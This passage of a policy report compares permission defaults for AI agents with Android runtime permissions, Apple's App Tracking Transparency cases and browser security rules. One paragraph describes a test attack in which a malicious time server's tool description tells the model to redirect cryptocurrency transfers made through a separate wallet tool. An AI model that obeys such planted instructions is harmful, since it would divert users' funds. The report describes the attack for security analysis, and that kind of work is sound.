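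Nvidia's NemoClaw runs the whole agent inside a sandbox, which takes less work than a fork because users don't have to maintain OpenClaw's code. It was the only one of the four products whose network filtering covered the whole agent. Its users do, however, exchange the project's defaults for Nvidia's. They could change those too, since Nvidia's sandbox software is also open, but people who choose a ready-made product may lack the time or skill to do so.

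Hosted versions also limit what a fork can achieve, because many people use whatever version their host installs. The project itself adapts to hosts too. In May, a test version began to recognise servers rented from the cloud company Fly as containers, so that they would get the container default for network access (OpenClaw, 2026).

Forking a protocol is even harder. If a company published a version of MCP that required every server to check its callers, agents using it couldn't connect to servers that didn't comply. The maker of a popular host application could get much the same result without a fork by blocking connections to unprotected servers. Developers of those servers would then have to add a login or lose that application's users. An open protocol therefore leaves considerable power with the companies that make the main applications.

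### Whether open defaults are corrected faster

The usual argument for open defaults is that more people can inspect them, so someone finds faults sooner, and anyone can write a fix. OpenClaw's record partly supports this. The project released security fixes within days of suddenly becoming popular, put tighter limits on the agent's tools about five weeks later, and by the end of March had started blocking add-ons that failed a safety scan.

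MCP moved more slowly. The first specification, released in November 2024, had no authorization scheme. The maintainers added one in March 2025 and revised it that June, but authorization was still optional in November 2025. Caution makes sense for a protocol because a new requirement can break thousands of servers that other people maintain.

Closed products can change quickly too. Microsoft added a consent step for personal folders within weeks of the first complaints about Windows agents. Press attention may have mattered more in that case than access to code. Quick changes can also make a product less safe, as when OpenClaw dropped its strictest default after five days.

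The larger weakness of open projects is getting corrections to people who already have the software. OpenClaw's March change applied only to new installations, and its updater is off unless the owner turns it on. When the project later introduced permission modes for individual sessions, existing sessions without a mode kept their old settings, according to OpenClaw. Anthropic, by contrast, could announce a date on which new Claude Code sessions would start in auto mode for most individual and team users who had never chosen a mode. A closed vendor can spread a bad change as quickly as a good one, though, and its users can't keep the old default by forking the software.

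## How Android changed what apps may do by default

Google had a far larger task than OpenClaw in getting a new default into existing software. In 2015 it changed how Android apps get their permissions, but other developers had written the apps, and many of those developers gained from the old rules. Google took three years to require app updates in its own store to follow the new rules, and eight to stop phones from installing apps that avoided them.

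### Accepting everything or doing without

In Android's first permission model, developers listed the permissions they wanted for an app in its manifest, a file packaged with the app. The phone showed the list just before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel, and saw no further permission prompts after accepting.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether people used the list of permissions. They surveyed 308 Android users in the United States and Canada, then watched and interviewed 25 people in a laboratory as they installed apps. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know that permissions existed.

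Survey respondents also answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, and only 3% got all three right. Some questions were hard, such as whether an app with permission to read the calendar can also edit it. In the laboratory, 24% of participants showed a reasonable understanding of permissions, and 20% could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of them. Felt and colleagues hoped that this minority could warn everyone else through reviews.

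Even users who paid attention to permissions could refuse one only by giving up the whole app. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) estimated how much people would have refused if they could. For one week, 36 people used phones with a modified version of Android that logged every time an app used a permission. The phones recorded 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75% of these requests, the user had no visible sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off.

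At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots from moments when an app had used one of 12 sensitive permissions, such as location or text messages. Thirty of the 36 said they would have blocked at least one request, and the group would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests overall. In about half of those cases, they saw no connection between the request and the app's purpose. One person couldn't see why an alarm clock needed to know their location. However, their answers had no effect on the apps, whereas a real refusal might have stopped an app from working.

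The study also showed that a phone can't ask every time, because apps requested the 12 sensitive permissions more than 200 times an hour per person. But if the phone asks only the first time, as the iPhone did, a person who approves a sensible request also approves later ones that happen out of sight. Wijesekera and colleagues suggested a classifier that would predict which requests a user would find surprising, so that the phone would ask only about those. Claude Code's auto mode also uses a classifier, but mostly to decide for the user.

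### What changed when apps had to ask

Android 6, released in October 2015, required apps to ask the user the first time they needed a sensitive permission. The user could refuse and keep the app, or change the answer later in the settings. Google chose this method just after Wijesekera and colleagues had criticised it.

The prompts cover only permissions that Google classes as "dangerous", such as access to contacts, the camera or location. Android automatically grants "normal" permissions, including internet access. Once a user lets an app read the contacts, the app can therefore send them to its maker without another prompt. By contrast, OpenShell's default policy and Docker's Balanced preset deny network access by default.

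*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded how people responded to the new prompts. Over 30 days, 1,719 participants from ten countries and territories made about 36,000 decisions on their own phones.

| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 16.7% |
| The user expected the request | 12.2% |
| The user didn't expect it | 26.9% |
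| The app gave an explanation first | 7.1% |
| The app gave no explanation | 15.4% |

An earlier study of 157 people, *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), had found nearly the same refusal rate, 16%. So phone users don't seem to have become much more careless as the prompts grew familiar, and they refuse more often than the Claude Code users who approved 93% to 97% of requests. Phone users most often refused because they could grant the permission later, didn't use the feature, or thought the app shouldn't need it, which suggests they gave the requests some thought.

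Still, people accepted almost three quarters of the requests that surprised them. A false explanation can also persuade people to approve a request, and Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 apps in which many of the stated purposes were wrong. Anthropic withholds an agent's explanations from its classifier for much the same reason. *Mobile App Runtime Permissions and the Privacy Paradox* (2026), a study of 525 Android users in China, adds that the prompts interrupt people in the middle of a task, which may undermine meaningful consent.

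### How Google moved apps it hadn't written

Every Android app declares a target version, the version of Android that its developer built it for. The new prompts appeared only if both the phone and the app's target had reached Android 6:

min(phone's version, app's target version) ≥ 6

An app that targeted Android 5 therefore kept its blanket approval even on a new phone. Google closed this gap in stages.

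| Date | New rule | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | apps that target Android 6 must ask | developers could keep updating apps under the old rules |
| August 2018 | new apps in the Play store must target Android 8 | existing apps could still get updates under the old rules |
| November 2018 | updates in the Play store must target Android 8 | apps without updates could stay in the store |
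| August 2019 | phones warn people who install a new app with an old target, from any source | people could install it anyway |
| 2023 | Android 14 refuses to install apps that target a version below Android 6 | apps already on the phone stay |

*Delaying Informed Consent* (Mayya and Viswanathan, 2019) attributes the long transition to fragmentation, meaning the large variety of Android hardware. Microsoft, with Windows Vista in 2007, and Apple, in 2012, had made all apps follow comparable changes at once. Android developers could instead choose when to switch during a three-year grace period. Mayya and Viswanathan tracked when more than 13,000 popular apps did so, and found that apps requesting more permissions than they needed tended to switch late. The final version of the study (Mayya and Viswanathan, 2025) adds that apps with advertising were also more likely to delay.

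Viswanathan told Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news site, that they had expected to find operational reasons for the delay rather than a strategy. Some developers probably did have such reasons, since *DPerm* (2017), which presents a tool for converting apps, describes the conversion as considerable work. But neglect can't explain most of the delay. In the sample studied in *Intra-Library Collusion* (2017), about 60% of apps still targeted an older version of Android, and developers had updated roughly 64% of those since Android 6 came out without moving them to the new permission system.

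Mayya and Viswanathan found that late apps lost downloads and user ratings, but many developers evidently delayed anyway. The store rule was harder to ignore, since a developer who refused it could no longer fix bugs or add features for Play users. A month before the rule took effect, Greenaway (2018) reminded game developers in *Updating your games for modern Android* that Google had announced it in 2017. Google's Cunningham (2019) reported that more than 150,000 apps added support for the new prompts during 2018. Some would have done so anyway, but the deadline seems to have worked.

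The Play store's rules don't bind apps from elsewhere. According to Cunningham, more than 95% of the spyware that Google detected outside the store deliberately targeted versions before Android 6 to avoid the permission prompts. Seven large Chinese companies, including Huawei, Xiaomi and Tencent, planned a rule similar to the Play store's for their own stores in 2019. Google needed the operating system to cover the remaining sources, and Android Developers' *Behavior changes* cites malware as the reason for the block in Android 14. Developers can still bypass that block with a testing command.

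The store's minimum target version keeps rising. According to Android Developers, new apps and updates have generally had to target Android 16 since 31 August 2026. Existing apps must target at least Android 15 to remain available to new users whose phones run a later version than the app targets. Android's own minimum for installing an app rises much more slowly. According to Bayton, a website on managing Android devices, Android 15 raised that minimum to a target of Android 7, and Android 16 left it there.

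### Permissions that end, and permissions that grow

Google later let users limit the permissions they granted. Android 10 added an option to share location only while using the app, and people in Cao and colleagues' study who had that version chose it for two thirds of the location requests they granted. The study's participants would have preferred to grant permission temporarily in 24% of all the grants they were asked about. Android 11 introduced one-time grants for location, the microphone and the camera.

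Android 11 also began to remove sensitive permissions from apps that people hadn't used for a few months. This change reached old phones much faster than the one in 2015. Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* that Google would extend it to phones running Android 6 to 10 through Google Play services, its background software, so owners didn't need a new version of Android. The feature is on by default only for apps that target Android 11 or later, but users can turn it on for apps that target earlier versions. Employers can exempt apps, and a developer whose app works mainly in the background can ask the user to switch the feature off.

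Other permissions can grow without a prompt. Android sorts them into groups, and a user who approves one member of a group also approves whatever members the app requests later:

P(after update) = P(before update) ∪ (new requests in approved groups)

*Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) describes an app that reads text messages to find login codes. If an update adds permission to send messages, Android 16 grants it silently. In the paper's data, 17% of the 2.2 million apps with more than one version had added a permission within a group they already used. This figure measures what apps requested, so it includes cases where the user had never approved the group. The records also go back to 2013, before the new permission model.

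Google's justification is prompt fatigue, but a notification can inform people without another prompt. Akanji and colleagues built an app that sends a notification when a permission grows. On one phone, it reported 23 such changes over 96 days, about one every four days.

### Who bore the cost

Developers had to convert their apps and make them handle users refusing a permission. A map app, for example, needs another way to proceed if the user won't share a location. Developers who switched early gave up blanket access while their competitors kept it, but those who switched late got fewer downloads and lower ratings. Abandoned apps slowly lose users, which also hurts the people who relied on them.

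Users bore the risk during the three-year grace period, because people who had heard that apps now had to ask for permission could still install one that didn't, even on a new phone. Google decided how long the period would last, and developers who need more time still have to ask Google for an extension.

A similar delay is likely if agent makers introduce new permission rules and let tool developers choose when to adopt them. Developers whose tools take more access than they need would have the least reason to hurry.

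### What agents can borrow from Android

AgentBound, the proposed sandbox for MCP servers, takes its list of permissions partly from Android. Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of agents from the research literature, broke each into technical actions and matched every action to the closest Android permission.

| Use of the agent | Closest Android permissions |
|---|---|
| Personal assistant | internet, calendar, notifications, files |
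| Medical work | internet, camera, microphone, files, body sensors |
| Route planning | precise and approximate location |
| Legal drafting | internet, files |

They then compared the result with macOS's permission system, because most MCP servers run on ordinary computers. They dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone, merged the two location permissions, and added some that Android lacks, such as running commands and reading environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a program inherits from the computer, and they often hold passwords or access keys. Bühler and colleagues found that 80% of the popular servers they analysed needed to read environment variables.

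AgentBound separates declaring a permission from granting it, as Android does. A server's manifest might declare that the server reads files, and the user then approves a particular folder when the server runs. This is more precise than Android's prompts, but it could bring back prompt fatigue, because the user must approve a folder every time the server needs a different one.

Pirch and colleagues propose something similar for skills such as OpenClaw's. A weather skill would declare that it needs the internet, and the agent's runtime would refuse it access to private email. They warn that people may tire of approving requests or grant too much. The timing also matters, because users who approve all of a skill's permissions when they install it face the same kind of screen that 83% of Felt's participants ignored.

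Permission expiry should be easier to apply to agents. If someone connects an agent to a mailbox for one job in March, the agent does not need that access in December. Agents that run on a schedule would need an exception, as background apps do on Android.

Google's control of the app store is the hardest part of Android's approach to copy. When Bühler and colleagues asked developers to review their servers' manifests, 74% never replied. The researchers could only ask, while Google could refuse to publish an update unless developers complied. The makers of popular agents, or the marketplaces for skills, could impose a comparable condition. They would then also decide which functions other companies' tools may request. Google has used that power on Android to keep some functions for its own assistant, Gemini.

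### Why permissions tell less about an agent

An app's permissions limit it, and so does its code. If C(x) is the set of actions that x's program can carry out, then

actions(x) = P(x) ∩ C(x)

A torch app with internet access won't book a flight, because nobody wrote code to do that. Researchers can inspect the app's code before users install it. Updates change apps, and some advertising software fetches new code from a server, but most apps do roughly the same things from one day to the next.

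For an agent with a command line, C(x) includes almost anything a computer can do, so its permissions are nearly the only limit, and its instructions don't narrow the range much. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill only describes how to reach a goal, and that the model chooses the tools as it works. The same skill can lead to different actions on different days. A declaration can therefore limit what a skill may do, but users can't tell from it what the skill will do. This also makes permission prompts less effective, because phone users decided which requests to refuse mainly by judging whether they fitted the app's purpose.

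One tool's description can change how an agent uses another tool, as one of Bühler and colleagues' tests shows. A malicious server's only advertised function was telling the time, but its description included an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers whenever it used a separate wallet tool. The time server didn't need access to the wallet, and AgentBound couldn't block the attack because the wallet was still contacting a destination it was allowed to use. On a phone, a clock app's description can't affect a banking app in this way.

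Agents also act inside other programs with the user's own authority. Android's permissions mostly control which apps can use particular resources, such as the camera or the contact list. An agent that operates a person's email program doesn't need separate permission to use the contacts, because the email program already has it. The recipient's server can't distinguish an email the agent sent from one the person sent.

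Android has long had a permission of this broader kind, the accessibility service, which lets an app read text on the screen while other apps are in use. Cao and colleagues had participants turn it on so that the research app could record how they answered other apps' prompts. A phone agent that reads and taps the screen needs at least as much access. One approval then covers the user's bank, messages and medical records, and a prompt for each resource no longer separates them.

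## Apple's tracking prompt and the competition cases against it

Android's permissions control what an app can read on a phone, but not what the app's maker does with the data. Apple has tried to control part of this since April 2021 through App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which requires apps on iPhones and iPads to show Apple's prompt before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Publishers and advertisers complained to competition authorities. France and Italy have fined Apple, and Germany has secured a redesign of the prompt, but none of the three has made Apple drop the prompt.

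### What iOS blocks and what Apple only forbids

Each device has an advertising identifier, the IDFA, which lets companies recognise the device in different apps. If a shoe shop's app and a news app both send this code to the same advertising company, that company can show shoe ads in the news app to people who have used the shop's app. Under ATT, Apple's iOS operating system gives an app only zeros in place of the code until the user taps "Allow".

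The rest of ATT is a set of rules. According to *Decision 25-D-02 of 31 March 2025* (2025) by the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority, Apple defines tracking as linking data from an app with data from other companies' apps, websites or offline sources for advertising, or sharing it with data brokers. If a user refuses tracking, the developer may not track them by other methods, such as matching scrambled email addresses. The developer also may not use fingerprinting, which identifies a device by combining details such as its model, language and time zone. Apple enforces these bans through its developer licence and app review, and it can reject or remove an app that breaks them.

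Developers can't replace the prompt or opt out of it. Apple sets its main sentence and buttons, and developers can add a short explanation. A fault in 2026 showed that developers depend completely on Apple's prompt. They found that in iOS 27.0 and 27.1 it never appeared for people with Italian Apple accounts. In *ATT*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, gquat reported that the same device showed the prompt normally with a Spanish account. Apps in Italy couldn't get the identifier because they had no way to ask for permission. A test version of iOS 27.2 restored the prompt, and Apple gave no cause in the thread.

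### What happened to tracking and advertising income

PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, reports that between 11% and 15% of users agreed to tracking after Apple launched the prompt. It also cites an industry average of 38% for early 2026, up from 35% a year earlier, from the measurement company Adjust. These figures may not be comparable, because the rate depends on whether it counts all users or only those who saw the prompt.

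The loss of the identifier cost publishers money. The consultancy gameBiz examined 15 apps between January and July 2026, and Axeptio's *International Privacy Gazette* published the results. About 80% of ads carried no identifier, and the rest earned 40% to 80% more per thousand views. If an ad without an identifier earns 1, an ad with one earns 1 + m, and a share s of ads carry one, the average is

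average income per ad = 1 + s × m

If 20% of ads carry an identifier (s = 0.2), the average ad earns 1.08 to 1.16 times as much as an ad without one. If every ad carried an identifier and the premium stayed the same, the average would be 1.4 to 1.8 times as much, so these apps earn roughly 23% to 36% less than they would then. This probably overstates the loss, since advertisers pay extra partly because identifiable users are now scarce. The sample is also small, and Axeptio sells consent software.

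Large companies lost income too. Meta told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion that year. Axeptio reports that Google's and Meta's advertising on iOS performed worse from 2021, and that AppLovin, which depends less on the identifier, took the lead. Meta's estimate complicates the French authority's view that ATT mainly hurts small publishers, while companies with plenty of their own data can adapt. But a small publisher with no other data could still have lost more relative to its size.

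*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after Apple introduced its tracking prompt. Apple's block on the advertising identifier (IDFA) worked, but the apps contained about as many tracking libraries as before, and a few used fingerprinting to create a shared substitute for the identifier. The technical block was therefore more effective than the rules that depended on app review.

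Apple might also have gained if publishers had switched from advertising to charging users, because it often takes a commission on those payments but generally gets no share of advertising income. A study by Reinhold Kesler, summarised by PPC Land, found little sign of such a switch. ATT raised the likelihood that an App Store app charged an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points relative to apps on Google Play. That figure doesn't cover subscriptions, on which Apple can also take a commission.

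### Why publishers had to ask twice

European law already required apps to get consent to use data for advertising. Publishers usually ask for it in their own window, called a consent management platform. Apple's prompt can't replace that window because it has too little space for the information the law requires and, at the time of the French investigation, couldn't link to more. A publisher that wanted to track users therefore had to show both.

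A single refusal was enough to prevent tracking, while permission required a "yes" in both windows:

P(tracking allowed) = P(yes to the first) × P(yes to the second, given yes to the first)

If 60% of users accept the first window and 60% of those accept the second, only 36% allow tracking, even though most of those asked agreed each time. The drop is smaller if people who accept once nearly always accept again, but a second request can never raise the share who allow tracking.

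The French data protection authority, the CNIL, agreed that people who refuse tracking should not be asked again for the same purpose. But it called requiring a second "yes" from those who accept an "unnecessary and artificial complexity", because a few changes, such as adding a link, would let Apple's prompt collect legally valid consent by itself. The CNIL also valued that the prompt made refusing as easy as accepting and mentioned tracking openly.

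Regulators had viewed ATT more favourably before they saw the finished prompt. In March 2021 the French competition authority declined to suspend ATT, partly because Apple had said that developers could add their own information to the prompt. The CNIL's first opinion relied on similar assurances. When both regulators looked at the prompt in use, they found that developers had very little freedom. Publishers also told investigators that Apple's reviewers changed their minds about which window should come first and rejected apps without a clear explanation.

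### How Apple asked for itself

Apple sells advertising in its App Store and, in some countries, in its News and Stocks apps. It personalises these ads with information such as a user's age, downloads and purchases. Until September 2021 this was on by default. The CNIL fined Apple in December 2022 for not having asked for consent. With iOS 15, Apple introduced a prompt for its own ads, which differed from the one it required of everyone else. The French, German and Polish authorities describe these differences:

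| | Other companies' apps | Apple's own apps |
|---|---|---|
| What the user is asked to accept | "tracking" across companies | "personalised" ads |
| Buttons, in order | "Ask App Not to Track", "Allow" | "Turn on", "Turn off" |
| What one "yes" covers | one app | all of Apple's apps |
| Most consent windows a user may see | four | two |

The Polish competition authority, UOKiK, announced its charges against Apple in *Is Apple restricting competition?* (2025), which gives the example of Barbara, who buys an iPad. She agrees to personalised advertising in one of Apple's apps, and her consent covers all of them. She then refuses to let other companies' apps "track" her, although Apple and those companies would both use her data to profile her for advertising. The example is hypothetical, and the document gives no figures for how often people answer this way.

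Apple replies that the two practices are different. It doesn't combine its data with other companies' data, so by its definition it doesn't track anyone. The same definition also exempts Meta from the prompt when it combines data from Facebook and Instagram. In the French case, Apple also argued that people don't realise how much data companies exchange, and that no milder measure would give users the same control.

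Using data inside one company really differs from passing it to dozens of others, but the French authority found that Apple drew the line where it suited Apple. Apple counted purchases inside other developers' apps as its own data, although its contracts described it as a third party to those developers' dealings with their users. Apple's reviewers also demanded the prompt from some publishers who said they used only their own data. In practice, Apple therefore defined tracking more broadly for others than for itself.

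### What the authorities decided

| Authority | Conduct at fault | Outcome | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, March 2025 | imposing a prompt that led to double consent, with lighter treatment for Apple | €150 million fine | under appeal |
| Italy, December 2025 | forcing developers to request consent twice for one purpose | €98.6 million fine | Apple said it would appeal |
| Germany, August 2026 | steering users differently in the two prompts, and double consent for others (preliminary view) | binding commitments, no fine | Apple must implement them |
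| Poland, November 2025 | different wording and design for Apple's ads (charges only) | none yet | no decision reported |

In *Targeted advertising*, its announcement of the fine, France's Autorité de la concurrence called the principle of ATT unproblematic and accepted that a dominant company may protect users more than the law requires. Under its legal test, the authority asked whether Apple had imposed the terms, whether they were necessary and proportionate to the aim, and whether they harmed others. It found that they were not necessary and proportionate, largely because the CNIL had identified a small change that would have kept the protection and removed the extra window. The fine covers conduct from April 2021 to July 2023.

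The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reached a similar result with a shorter argument. It found that making developers ask for consent twice was disproportionate, because Apple could have protected users equally well by letting developers get consent in one step. On this reasoning, Apple couldn't have solved the problem just by showing the same prompt in its own apps, since developers would still have had to ask twice.

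Equal treatment was the centre of the German case. The Bundeskartellamt (2025), Germany's competition authority, said in its preliminary assessment that Apple's definition of tracking left out Apple's own use of data across its services, that other apps had to show more windows, and that the wording steered people towards accepting Apple's request and refusing everyone else's. Apple rejected this assessment but offered changes, which became binding in August 2026:

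- Apple removes the warning hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the prompt for other companies' apps.
- It brings the wording and the order of the choices in the two prompts closer together.
- Publishers get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, and a button that leads to details.
- They may merge Apple's prompt with their own consent window, so that one answer counts for both.

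The commitments last seven years, and an independent trustee will monitor them and handle disputes between Apple and publishers. ZAW's *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach of antitrust* (2026), a statement from one of the German advertising associations that complained, presents the outcome as a finding that Apple broke the law. PPC Land reports that the case ended without such a finding. A formal finding would make it easier for companies to sue for damages.

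Apple said it still considered the old prompt clear and effective, and that German data protection authorities agreed, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agrees to Make 'App Tracking Transparency' Changes in Germany* (2026). This defence is only partly right. PPC Land reports that the authorities welcomed ATT as a matter of policy but didn't think data protection law required it.

The commitments bind Apple only in Germany, but Hirst and Crofts (2026) reported in *Apple settles German antitrust probe into app tracking policy with EU changes* that Apple would change the prompt across the EU. From iOS 27.2, only the new prompt will be available in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, according to company documentation cited in a developer's post in Apple's *App Tracking Transparency* forum. According to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*, the Paris Court of Appeal refused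 in April 2026 to exclude the complainant associations from the French appeal but had not yet ruled on the substance.

### Whether the new prompt protects users less

EPIC, an American privacy group, defends ATT as a rare gain for users and sees the competition cases as a threat to it. The German remedy gives this worry some support. The CNIL had called the mention of tracking "essential information" because it alerts people to how much data may end up in their profile. The Bundeskartellamt had the word removed because publishers found it alarming. A 4,000-character text from a publisher could inform users better, but few people read that much before opening a game.

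Andreas Mundt, the Bundeskartellamt's president, said the aim was a free and informed decision rather than more consent, and publishers must accept whatever consent rate results. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, complains that the old prompt told people almost nothing about how allowing tracking in one app would differ from allowing it in another. If consent rises under the new prompt, it could be because people understand the request better or merely because they find it less frightening.

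The authorities could instead have made the prompts equal by requiring Apple to use the word "tracking" and the hand symbol for its own ads. Equal treatment doesn't determine how strict the common rule should be, so a regulator that cares about protection has to decide that separately.

### An equal-treatment test for agent permissions

UOKiK, Poland's competition authority, describes Apple as "a kind of regulator" within its own system. Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) rules became, in effect, regulation for a whole industry because developers had no other way to reach iPhone users. A company that controls the infrastructure AI agents run on could regulate them in the same way by requiring every agent to show a prompt before it reads a user's email or files.

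The decisions imply a test for whether such a prompt favours the company's own agent, although no authority has applied it to agents. Where a first-party agent and a rival would do the same thing with a user's data, both should face:

- the same prompt, at the same point in the task
- the same wording, with the choices in the same order
- the same burden, including the number of approvals, how long each one lasts and how easily the user can withdraw it

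This is stricter than the German remedy, which lets Apple keep two prompts as long as they are more alike. For the number of approvals, the test can be written as a condition. If N(x, e) is the number of times a user must agree before agent x may have effect e, then for every e

N(rival, e) ≤ N(first-party, e)

Permission requests and settings have to describe the effect from the user's side. Otherwise a platform can do what Apple did and define the sensitive act so that the definition covers only its rivals. For example, an operating system's own assistant might read a person's recent activity under a setting called "personalised help", while a rival must ask to "monitor your activity". Both get access to the same information, so both need the same wording. If the platform's assistant gets this access during the computer's setup, rivals should also be able to ask once, rather than for each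 program.

The condition for Copilot on Windows covered only the permissions users can grant. A rival could meet it and still lose most of its users during the prompts.

A platform could justify a stricter prompt where the risk is greater. For example, an agent that sends files to a remote server exposes them to more people than one that works on the device. The stricter prompt should then apply to every agent that sends files off the device, including the platform's own. Under the French approach, the platform would also have to show that the extra step is necessary and that no simpler one would protect users as well. If an employer has already approved the same access, for instance, the platform should accept that approval instead of asking the employee again.

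Outsiders can check much of this with Michael and Roesner's method, by counting the prompts each agent shows on the same tasks. Checking is harder when a classifier decides which actions need approval, because the classifier may stop one company's agent more often even if the rules are identical. In that case, the platform would have to publish how often it blocks each agent on matched tasks. Rival developers would also need written reasons for a refusal and someone outside the platform to hear a complaint, which publishers on the iPhone lacked until Germany required a trustee.

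## How browser makers set rules for the web

Apple could impose its tracking prompt because developers had no other way to reach iPhone users. No company has that much control over the web, where people can choose among several browsers, but a few browser makers still set many of the rules that websites follow. Nvidia presents its agent safety platform as a repeat of the browser makers' success. It says the web became safe when browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages, and that agents must now be treated the same way.

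### What a browser does with a stranger's code

Most web pages contain programs that run on the visitor's computer. The main protection against them is the same-origin policy, which dates from Netscape's browser of 1995. An origin is the combination of a protocol (such as https), a host name and a port. A script can normally read data from another page only if the two origins match exactly:

(protocol, host, port) of the script's page = (protocol, host, port) of the other page

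A script on a shop's page therefore can't read the user's email in another tab, although the same browser is logged in to both sites. The policy restricts sending data to another site less than reading data from it. For years a malicious page could make the browser submit a form to the user's bank with the user's login attached. Browser makers and websites had to add separate defences against that.

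A sandbox protects the rest of the computer by running a page's code in a process that can't open the user's files or start other programs. Since 2018, Chrome on desktop computers has separated sites rather than tabs, although Nvidia describes each tab as a sandbox. An advertisement from another site therefore runs in a separate process from the page around it.

A web page needs the user's permission to use the camera or microphone, access their location, or send notifications. The user's decision applies only to that page's origin, so letting a map site access their location does not give a news site access.

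### How Google pushed websites to encrypt

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. With plain HTTP, anyone who controls part of the network between them can read or change the page. Each website decides which to use, but Google found ways to make HTTP less attractive.

In February 2015 Joel Weinberger, of Google's Chrome team, told several standards mailing lists that Chrome would start to require encryption for functions that websites already used, including location and full-screen display. That August, in *Intent to Remove*, Weinberger (2015) proposed removing camera and microphone access from unencrypted pages. Chrome blocked location access on those pages in 2016. Chromium's *Deprecating Powerful Features on Insecure Origins* acknowledged that millions of sites still didn't support encryption. Their owners had to add it or lose the functions, and users could no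 longer share their location with an unencrypted page even if they wanted to.

Google then announced that Chrome would label every HTTP page "not secure" from July 2018 (Schechter, 2018, *A secure web is here to stay*). Encryption spread quickly over these years. The figures for 2015 and 2020 come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), and those for 2018 come from Help Net Security's *Chrome will mark HTTP pages as “not secure”*.

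| Period | Encrypted share of Chrome's traffic |
|---|---|
| 2015 | about 30–45% |
| early 2018 | 68% on Android and Windows, 78% on ChromeOS and Mac |
| around 2020 | about 95–99% |
| 2020 to 2025 | little further change |

Much of the rise came before the label, so the label can't have caused all of it. Google's search engine had favoured encrypted sites since 2014, and from late 2015 a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt gave away the certificates that sites need for HTTPS. The figures don't separate these causes, but Google owned two of the main ones, Chrome and search.

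Since October 2026, Chrome has by default asked all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the label wasn't enough because people overlook it, it never appears on pages that immediately redirect elsewhere, and it appears only after the browser has made the risky connection.

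Google waited to add this prompt until it would be rare. In a trial that Thompson and colleagues describe, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for sites a person visits regularly, and it skips private addresses such as a home router's settings page. Google also contacted the companies behind the most unencrypted traffic so that they could switch to encryption first. Makers of coding agents, by contrast, started with constant prompts and looked for a replacement after people had stopped reading them.

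### A vote that failed and a limit that came anyway

A certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real website. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the site's address. Each browser or operating system has a list of the authorities it trusts, and its maker decides who is on the list.

Certificate issuers and browser makers meet in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body that writes common rules for certificates. A proposal passes if it wins two thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers' votes, not counting abstentions. Website owners, who have to install the certificates, have no vote. The Forum has voted repeatedly on how long a certificate may last, in *Ballot 185* (2017), *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), *Ballot SC031* (2020) and *Ballot SC081v3* (2025).

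| Vote | Proposal | Issuers, yes–no | Browser side, yes–no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | shorter lifetimes | 1–24, 3 abstaining | 2–2 | failed |
| September 2019 | from 825 days to 398 | 11–20, 2 abstaining | 7–0 | failed |
| July 2020 | adopt browser makers' own requirements, including 398 days | 15–4, 1 abstaining | 5–0, 1 abstaining | passed |
| April 2025 | from 398 days to 47, in steps | 25–0, 5 abstaining | 4–0 | passed |

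The 2019 record incorrectly lists the proposal as meeting the two-thirds requirement. The proposal received 11 of 31 votes, or 35%, and the same page lists the ballot as failed.

Browser makers wanted shorter lifetimes because a certificate can outlive the facts it certifies. A site's address may change hands, for example, while the old owner still holds a valid certificate. Issuers could also reuse an earlier check when they issued a new certificate, so a mistake could survive for

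reuse period + certificate lifetime

Under the 2019 rules, a check of who controls an address was good for 825 days and a certificate for another 825, a total of 1,650 days, or about four and a half years. The failed proposal would have cut the total to 796 days. When the 2025 schedule is complete, a check will be good for 10 days and a certificate for 47, a total of 57. Shorter lifetimes also help phase out weak cryptography faster. According to Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020), phasing out certificates that relied on MD5, a broken method, took five years because certificates could last that long.

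The issuers had reasonable objections. In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained that Entrust voted no because the security problems were hypothetical and nobody had produced a full analysis of the benefits. Bailey also cited a survey by DigiCert, another issuer, in which 81% of the customers who responded opposed the change and 70% replaced their certificates without automation. For customers without automation, halving the certificate lifetime would roughly double the work.

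Five months after the vote, Apple told the Forum that its devices would reject any new certificate valid for more than 398 days, starting on 1 September 2020. Coclin (2020), in *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates*, writing for DigiCert, called the decision unilateral. Helme, in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, estimated Safari's market share at around 18% and considered that enough to enforce the limit alone. Few websites can afford a certificate that fails on every iPhone, so the strictest large browser sets the limit for all:

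longest usable lifetime = min(Forum's limit, Apple's limit, Google's limit, …)

One big browser maker can therefore tighten the rule for the whole web, but none can loosen it alone.

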